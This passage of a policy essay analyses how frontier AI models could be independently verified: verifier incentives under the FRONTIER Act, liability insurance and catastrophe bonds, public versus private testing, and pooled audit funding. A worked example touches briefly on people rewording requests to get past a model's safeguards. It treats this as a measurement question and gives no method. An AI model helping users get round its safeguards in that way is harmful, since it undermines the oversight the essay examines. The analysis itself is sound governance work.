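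AI Frontiers mainly objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, giving the verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, replies that no developer wants a slow or incompetent verifier, and that the Department of Commerce can take away a verifier's licence for biased or shoddy work.

The first half of that reply does not answer the objection, because a developer that wants speed and a low price is not looking for a strict verifier. The threat to the licence is more serious, but officials have to notice the bad work first. Suppose a lax verifier's clients have a 2% chance each year of a disaster that would expose it. The verifier then has about an 82% chance of going ten years without being exposed this way. Repeat assessments could catch it sooner, if officials order them at random and not only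 after something looks wrong.

Lawsuits would not add much pressure, because the FRONTIER Act would make licensed verifiers immune from claims over a catastrophe unless they commit wilful misconduct. Brundage and colleagues support some protection, warning that auditors, who have far less money than developers, may refuse to examine the riskiest systems if one mistake could bankrupt them. But they would protect only auditors who follow best practice, while the bill would also protect careless ones.

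Connecticut's new pilot scheme may provide some evidence. It allows up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully shielding them from liability. If companies tend to choose the verifier that rejects the fewest applicants, the critics will have a strong case.

### Insurers with their own money at stake

An alternative published by both AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law & AI is to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that approves a careless developer has to pay when something goes wrong, so it has a reason to inspect properly. An essay from the Institute for Law & AI adds an argument from fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but the owner gains nothing from their safety, so he or she spends too little. A company that insures most of the neighbourhood saves money on all the houses.

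The price is hard to set. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. If its yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, the insurer needs $100 million a year just to cover the expected loss. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the insurer needs $10 million. The insurer can't learn from experience which chance is right. If five companies each ran frontier models for six years without a catastrophe, that record would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with any yearly chance up to about 10% per company.

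CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on one in aviation, to supply the missing data on losses. The database would help with frequent losses, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's records, but not with disasters that have never happened. For such disasters, CSIS wants Congress to prepare a government backstop. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) similarly proposes combining compulsory private insurance with an industry pool for recurring losses and federal reinsurance for the rarest events.

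A backstop makes the insurance affordable, but it weakens the insurer's incentive to prevent disasters, which is the reason for having the insurance. An insurer whose liability stops at $1 billion bears 1% of the cost of a $100 billion disaster, and it will spend on prevention accordingly. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* expects cover in the billions for AI agents to be achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but treats catastrophic risk as a separate problem.

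Another reply avoids the need for one correct price. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a disaster happens. Developers with worse scores on an independent safety index would pay higher interest. The market could then price the risk, but someone would have to assess the developers for the index and someone else would have to vouch for the assessors.

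Developers might also insure one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that if each company were partly liable for its rivals' catastrophes, the companies would have reason to monitor one another and might form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have. Developers would at least know what to look for, but they use many of the same methods and would probably have the same blind spots.

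Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. The pricing problem supports this view. An insurer could be good at judging whether an AI agent is safe enough to process invoices but bad at judging whether a model could help start an epidemic.

### When should governments do the testing?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in industries such as aviation, finance and telecommunications. It divides each audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. Aviation regulators are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

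Governments tended to do more of the work themselves when potential harm to outsiders was high, risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. All four conditions apply to the most dangerous abilities of frontier models. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies run the critical safety tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could audit companies' governance and security, and run the tests that need only ordinary access.

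The study describes who audits dangerous industries but doesn't measure whether the arrangement works. The evidence from aviation is mixed. A government can have full legal authority and still depend on the company's engineers, as American regulators did with the Boeing 737 MAX. They had delegated much of its certification to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people.

Public testers also face political pressure. The US centre's comparison of DeepSeek with American models was released alongside a minister's boast about American dominance, and a minister seeking a developer's investment could press for a favourable result. Publishing the test plan and the pass mark before anyone sees a score, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for auditors, would make results harder to manipulate. A government could still test only foreign models, and the best protection against that is to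 let other qualified evaluators test the models it leaves out.

### Too few people, too many secrets

Every proposal needs evaluators, and there are not many. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on third-party safety evaluation of frontier AI. Stein and colleagues think a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds. If the US and the EU both hired on that scale, they could employ everyone in the field and leave nobody to check their work.

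In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, evaluators describe skills split between one community that understands independence and evidence and another that understands how AI systems fail. Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, says clients can't tell which firms are competent, and he would build an accreditation system first.

Several partial remedies could start soon. A lead auditor could hire specialists for single tasks, and academics could train as part-time auditors. People who recently left a developer could work on narrow technical questions without leading the audit. Accreditors will be tempted to set a low standard at first so that enough firms pass, and may then struggle to raise it. A public body that needed to act quickly could instead limit compulsory audits to the few most dangerous models.

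Developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Other industries handle this with supervised reading rooms, company-issued laptops, and "clean teams", whose members may see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Newer software can let evaluators test a model without either side seeing the other's confidential material. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

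These methods protect access, but they don't settle what an evaluator may publish, which was the problem with METR's assessment of Anthropic. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could read the original report and decide whether the developer had removed too much, which is better than leaving the decision to the developer. But the bill exempts the reports from freedom of information requests, so the public would have to trust the officials.

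### A common fund

A pooled fund could break the financial link between developers and auditors under any of these schemes. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading developers each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund run by an independent non-profit. The fund would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them so that none depended on one company for long. Each large company would contribute roughly $10–50 million. At Brundage and colleagues' estimated prices, $10 million would buy up to ten level 2 audits.

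An experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, suggests that this could make a large difference. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made all these changes together, so the rechecking may explain part of the effect. It is also easier to remeasure a chimney's emissions than to settle whether a model is dangerous.

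Koivula and Tlaie would start with money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. As long as the payments are voluntary, a company that dislikes its assessors can stop contributing. A compulsory levy would remove that threat.

### Dividing the work

A fund can reduce bias, but it doesn't settle who should decide how much risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act has the verifier both estimate a risk and judge whether it is worth taking, and an insurer does the same when it sets a price. Alternatively, a political body could set the question and the acceptable risk, a technical body could judge whether the test is valid, and a separate body could accredit the evaluators.

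A developer wants to offer a new model to the public. Before any testing, a parliamentary committee asks how much more often untrained people complete a dangerous laboratory task with the model than with internet search. It sets a limit of 10 percentage points on the difference. The developer may release the model if the whole 95% confidence interval is below 10, but not if the whole interval is above 10. If the interval includes 10, the developer may offer the model only to approved customers while the evaluators run a larger trial.

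The accreditation body assigns an evaluator from its list, after checking that the team has the right skills and owns no shares in the developer. A levy funds the work. The body has no say over the result.

The evaluator tests 400 volunteers, giving half of them the model and the other half only internet search. In the model group, 90 of the 200 finish the task, compared with 80 of the 200 in the search group. Another 16 people in the model group give up when the model's safeguards block their requests.

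Five technical reviewers vote on each question separately and at the same time. They all accept the grading and the way the evaluator formed the groups, but they split 3–2 over the 16 who gave up. The majority counts them as failures because they did fail. The minority counts them as successes because it thinks a determined attacker would have reworded the request until it worked.

| | Majority's count | Minority's count |
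|---|---|---|
| Finished with the model | 90 of 200 (45%) | 106 of 200 (53%) |
| Finished with internet search | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Difference | 5 points | 13 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −5 to 15 | 3 to 23 |
| Interval with 1,000 people in each group and the same rates | 1 to 9 | 9 to 17 |

Both intervals from the first trial include 10, so the developer may serve only approved customers, whichever count is right. The reviewers didn't have to decide whether 10 points was a sensible limit, and the politicians didn't have to judge the statistics. It is also easy to tell who should hear an appeal. A second accredited team can examine the same records if the developer thinks the evaluator miscounted, but the developer has to persuade the committee if it thinks the limit is too strict.

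Then the larger trial finds the same rates. The interval is now entirely below 10 on the majority's count, so the developer may release the model to everyone, but it still includes 10 on the minority's count, which would keep the restriction in place. The disagreement over counting made no difference before, but now that the extra data have reduced the statistical uncertainty, it determines whether the restriction is lifted.

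Some of that disagreement is technical. Testers could measure how often persistent people get past the safeguards. But they would first need to know whether to plan for the persistence of a bored student or of an organised group. That is a judgment about which dangers the public should guard against, and a three-to-two vote among statisticians and biologists is a poor way to make it.

### Can anyone separate validity from acceptable risk?

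The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't leave such judgments to others. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. On this view, reviewers who call a test "valid enough" are also judging how much risk is acceptable.

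Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and let others decide what to do, without accepting or rejecting anything themselves. In the invented case, the reviewers could use the first trial to give the committee two probabilities that the true effect is above 10 points, assuming no earlier evidence about the effect. The probability is about 16% if attackers give up as the volunteers did, and about 73% if they persist. The committee would then have to say which attackers it had in mind.

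Jeffrey's solution works when reviewers notice they have made a choice. Here they noticed because they split 3–2. If all five had counted the 16 people as failures without thinking about it, the committee would have received a single number and no warning. Evaluators make many such choices long before a review, often with the client's help. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom, "A hundred percent of the time, I am co-working to help define good." If the client is the developer, the company being tested helps define what counts as passing.

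The political body may also fail to do its part. Legislators seldom want to put a number on the harm they will accept, and may hand the decision back to the experts by choosing a phrase such as "reasonable safety". Britain's Health and Safety Executive is more definite. For industrial hazards, it treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as roughly the most that a member of the public should have to tolerate. But it has long records of factory accidents to help it judge what such a number means in practice, and nobody has comparable records for frontier models.

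A single mixed panel would handle some of this better. An official who sat with the evaluators while they planned the trial might have asked what would happen if people kept trying, and an engineer could have told her how much it would cost to find out. With separate bodies, the question came up only after 400 people had taken part, and the answer might arrive after the developer had replaced the model. One panel would also be accountable for the whole decision. Separate bodies can blame one another, because politicians can say they followed the science and scientists can say they only answered the question.

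Most of those advantages come from planning the test together. When a mixed panel also gives the verdict, members who think the model is too dangerous can present their objections as doubts about the test, even if the panel votes on each question separately.

Politicians and evaluators could therefore meet before the trial and leave reviewers who take no part in the decision to judge its validity. If the reviewers disagreed about something like the 16 volunteers, they could send just that question back to the joint group. An afternoon's discussion before the trial might have settled it, for instance by having the evaluators tell every volunteer to keep trying after a refusal.
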